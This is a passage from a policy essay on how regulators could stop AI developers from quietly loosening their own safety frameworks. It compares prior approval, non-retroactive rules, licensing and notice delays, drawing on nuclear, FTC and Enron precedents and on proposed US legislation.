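The closest current proposal is Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Transformer reports would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The regulator would approve the model, not the change to the framework. If the regulator applied its own criteria, the developer would gain nothing by deleting S from its framework. But if the regulator checked only whether the developer had followed its own framework, amending the framework the day before would work as well as it does now.

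Approving changes also requires a baseline to compare them with. The NRC compares each change with commitments it has already accepted, but nobody outside the AI companies has accepted their frameworks in that sense. A law that made the current texts the baseline would bind developers with detailed frameworks to many commitments and other developers to very few. It would also preserve Anthropic's framework without the commitment to pause. If developers knew the starting date in advance, they could loosen their rules before then.

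### Keeping the old promise for the old model

In the Gateway Learning case, the FTC objected to the company applying a looser privacy policy to information it already held. Under the settlement, the company could apply material changes retroactively only with its customers' express consent. It could still write a looser policy for information it collected later.

The equivalent in AI would be to hold each model to the framework that was in force when the developer started training it. If a developer deleted the requirement for S on day 1, it could train its next model under the new rule, but it still couldn't release the model that had already crossed T on day 2 without S. Training and testing a new model takes time, so outsiders would usually have months to examine a looser rule before any model was released under it.

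This device avoids some of the problems of approval. The regulator doesn't have to judge whether S works, and the developer can still change its rules for future models. It also removes much of the temptation to write a rule to fit a particular model's test results, since the new rule could not apply to that model.

It is hard to decide what counts as the same model, because developers keep training models after release and give the results new names and numbers. If a week of extra training produced a "new" model, the developer could escape the old rule in a week. But if every descendant counted as the same model, the old rule might never expire. The privacy case didn't raise this problem, because a customer's address remains the same piece of information however often a company copies it.

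Consent is also harder to arrange. Gateway Learning's customers could release the company from its promise, but no customer of an AI developer can accept a risk of mass casualties on behalf of everyone else. If the old rule turned out to be harmful, someone, most likely a regulator, would have to consent on the public's behalf, and the consent requirement would then work much like prior approval. The closest equivalent to such a requirement in AI is currently the FTC's general power over unfair practices.

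### Rules that somebody else holds

Legislators could also remove some rules from the developer's control. A nuclear plant's licence contains technical specifications, and the operator may not alter the plant in ways that depart from them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can change, suspend or revoke the licence. If the NRC finds a plant's emergency preparedness inadequate and the problem remains after four months, it determines whether to shut the reactor down. It can consider whether the deficiency is significant for that plant and whether the operator has taken adequate interim measures.

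If T and S were in a licence, the developer in the example could delete them from its framework on day 1 without changing what it had to do on day 2. Licensing is the most demanding form of outside control. A legislature could instead set a binding minimum for every developer without requiring approval of individual models, or governments could agree on common thresholds.

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, none of which had become law. Transformer reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how much control over the rules they would take away from developers.

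| Proposal | What it would add | What it would mean for deleting S |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | The developer could delete S, but the government could still block the model |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before the release of an advanced model | The deletion would matter only if the regulator relied on the developer's framework |
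| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability, and a power to limit how fast capabilities grow | Evaluators could see that S was missing, and the developer might have to pay for resulting harm |

The power to block a model is strong even without written standards, because the government could use it whatever the developer's framework required. But a regulator with no agreed threshold would have to argue anew each time that a model was dangerous enough to stop, probably against a company with much better information. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures also would not take effect for 18 months. At the pace of Anthropic's revisions in 2026, a developer could change its rules many times before the Act constrained it.

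The White House Accord's commitments are voluntary and weaker in law, but they will apply sooner. According to Reuters, minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The standards could restrict how a company amends its framework, for example by requiring its auditor to review any loosening before a release. If they cover only matters such as record-keeping and staffing, the developer in the example could meet them and still delete S.

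Enron also shows the risk of letting companies choose their own auditors. Its accounting firm, Andersen, gave it a clean opinion every year, although Andersen's staff often worried internally about Enron's accounts. One wrote that the plan for Fastow's funds had "Conflicts galore". Andersen also provided Enron with consulting and internal audit services. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that Enron's board had failed to ensure the auditor's independence, and recommended barring auditors from doing such work for the companies they audit. A similar bar would be sensible in the Accord, since an auditor who also helps a developer build S has a reason to find S adequate.

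OpenAI has asked governments to go further and establish "shared safety bars for when and how development should slow or stop" across the whole industry. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, the company also calls for compatible safety frameworks between nations and a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's body for evaluating AI models. It supports California's and New York's laws, a similar one in Illinois, and a comprehensive federal framework.

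Shared thresholds would answer the best argument for competitor clauses. If every developer had to have S before releasing a model past T, a company that waited three months for S would have less reason to fear that a careless rival would overtake it. But rivals outside the agreement could still release without S, and a badly set threshold would affect every developer it covered. Until governments set shared thresholds, a developer gives up little by calling for them, and OpenAI can still amend its own halt rule.

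An outside body that controls the rules can also loosen them, and companies will lobby it to do so. The NRC relaxed its control over quality programmes in 1999, after the industry petitioned for the change. However, it published the petition, invited comments and gave written reasons for granting only part of the request. It also had no reactor of its own that stricter rules could delay.

### The same release under each device

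The table assumes that S will be ready around day 90 and that the developer would amend on day 1 if it could.

| Device | Earliest release without S | Does amending on day 1 still work? | Easiest way around the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure within four business days | Day 2 | Yes | Call the decision an interpretation |
| Enumeration | Day 2 | Yes, but in plain sight | Treat the change as immaterial |
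| Delay of 90 days | Day 91 | No, since S is ready first | Loosen the rule months in advance |
| Approval, with a 60-day limit | When the regulator agrees, or day 61 if it doesn't reply | Only if the regulator agrees or is slow | Write a vague rule from the start |
| No retroactive loosening | Never, for this model | No, but it works for the next one | Present an updated model as a new one |
| Outside rule-holder | When the rule-holder drops the requirement | No | Lobby the rule-holder |

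Disclosure and enumeration leave the choice to the developer but make it more embarrassing. They may be enough for a company with a reputation to protect, but probably not for one like xAI, which has never published an account of its revisions. The other four devices can keep the model off the market.

Delay and enumeration would work well together, because critics need to know what is about to change early enough to act before the release. With both, they would know on day 1 that the developer planned to drop S, and they would have three months to persuade the company, its board or a legislature to intervene. The government wouldn't need experts who could judge S, only an office that could check the list and the dates.

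### Whether hard-to-change rules produce weak promises

The nuclear industry's petition is the best available evidence on what happens when a regulator makes self-written commitments hard to reduce. According to the NRC's *Changes to Quality Assurance Programs* (1999), the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, argued that the phrase "reduction in commitment" had led to long and sometimes unnecessary disputes. Even a reorganisation, a slightly less frequent audit or the adoption of a newer technical standard could count as a reduction, whatever its effect on safety.

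NEI estimated that getting such changes approved cost the whole industry more than $1 million a year, a modest sum for an industry of that size. Its more serious complaint was that operators were occasionally reluctant to pursue improvements in quality or safety because getting approval took so much work. NEI was an interested party, but the NRC agreed that its own rule was too strict about minor changes, so it added the list of six permitted ones.

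The NRC rejected NEI's main proposal, which was to require approval only for changes that affected safety in specified ways, such as making an accident more likely. Engineers can often work out how a hardware change will affect a plant's reliability, but the NRC knew of no way to do this for changes in training or in who reports to whom. Under NEI's proposal, operators could therefore have made many doubtful changes without approval.

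AI frameworks contain both kinds of commitment. A developer can test how many attempts at misuse get through with and without S, so a regulator could reasonably ask about the effect of removing it. Nobody can calculate how much risk a company adds by testing its models every six months instead of every three, or by letting the chief executive decide without the safety committee. For these commitments, it makes more sense to ask whether the company has promised less than before. The newer reactor regulations also use two tests. According to the eCFR, an operator needs approval to reduce commitments in its quality programme, but for its emergency plan the test is whether the change reduces its ability to respond to an emergency.

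The nuclear case also shows how slowly an outside authority may correct its own rule. NEI sent its petition in June 1995, and the revised rule took effect in April 1999. AI safety frameworks have existed for less than four years. A regulator of these frameworks would need a list of permitted changes from the start and a quick way to add to it.

A different objection is that companies will promise less if they know they can't easily take a promise back. In an invented example, a strict rule would bring a developer $30 million in extra trust from customers, recruits and governments, but there is a 30 per cent chance that the rule will prove unworkable. If the developer could amend the rule at a cost of $20 million, its expected loss would be 0.3 × 20, or $6 million, so it would publish the rule. If it could never amend the rule and an unworkable one would cost it $150 million, its expected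 loss would be $45 million, so it would publish something weaker.

Now suppose that a regulator decides on amendments and lets the developer out of 80 per cent of the rules that really are unworkable. The expected loss becomes

$$0.3\times(0.8\times 20+0.2\times 150)=13.8$$

or about $14 million. The developer publishes the strict rule after all. On these numbers, the developer isn't put off by having to ask permission. It is put off by the chance of being stuck with a bad rule, and a competent regulator makes that chance small.

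The calculation also overstates the benefit of making rules easy to amend, because it assumes that a strict promise earns the same trust however easily the company can withdraw it. People who watched Anthropic drop its commitment to pause will probably value the next such promise less. If the trust earned by an easily amended promise is worth only $5 million, the developer no longer gains from making one, and would adopt the strict rule only in a system that made it fairly hard to withdraw.

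Vague first drafts are a harder problem, because a developer that promises "appropriate" safeguards can replace one safeguard with almost any other and plausibly deny that it has reduced a commitment. Stelling and colleagues' scores suggest that most frameworks were already vague before anyone proposed making them hard to change, and a control on loosening them would give companies another reason to keep them vague. The NRC limits vagueness by requiring each quality programme to meet federal criteria, whatever else the operator promises. A similar minimum for AI would have to specify at least which capabilities need a threshold and how precisely the safeguard must be defined. A company could still promise little beyond that minimum.

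Companies might also hesitate to add experimental safeguards if they could never remove them. A regulator could let them label a new safeguard a trial with a fixed end date, after which dropping it would not count as loosening the rules.

The same approach could help when a safeguard is late. If the developer used interim protections and published the reasons, a regulator could excuse one model from the requirement for S for three months instead of approving the deletion of S. After that, the requirement would apply again unless the regulator decided otherwise.
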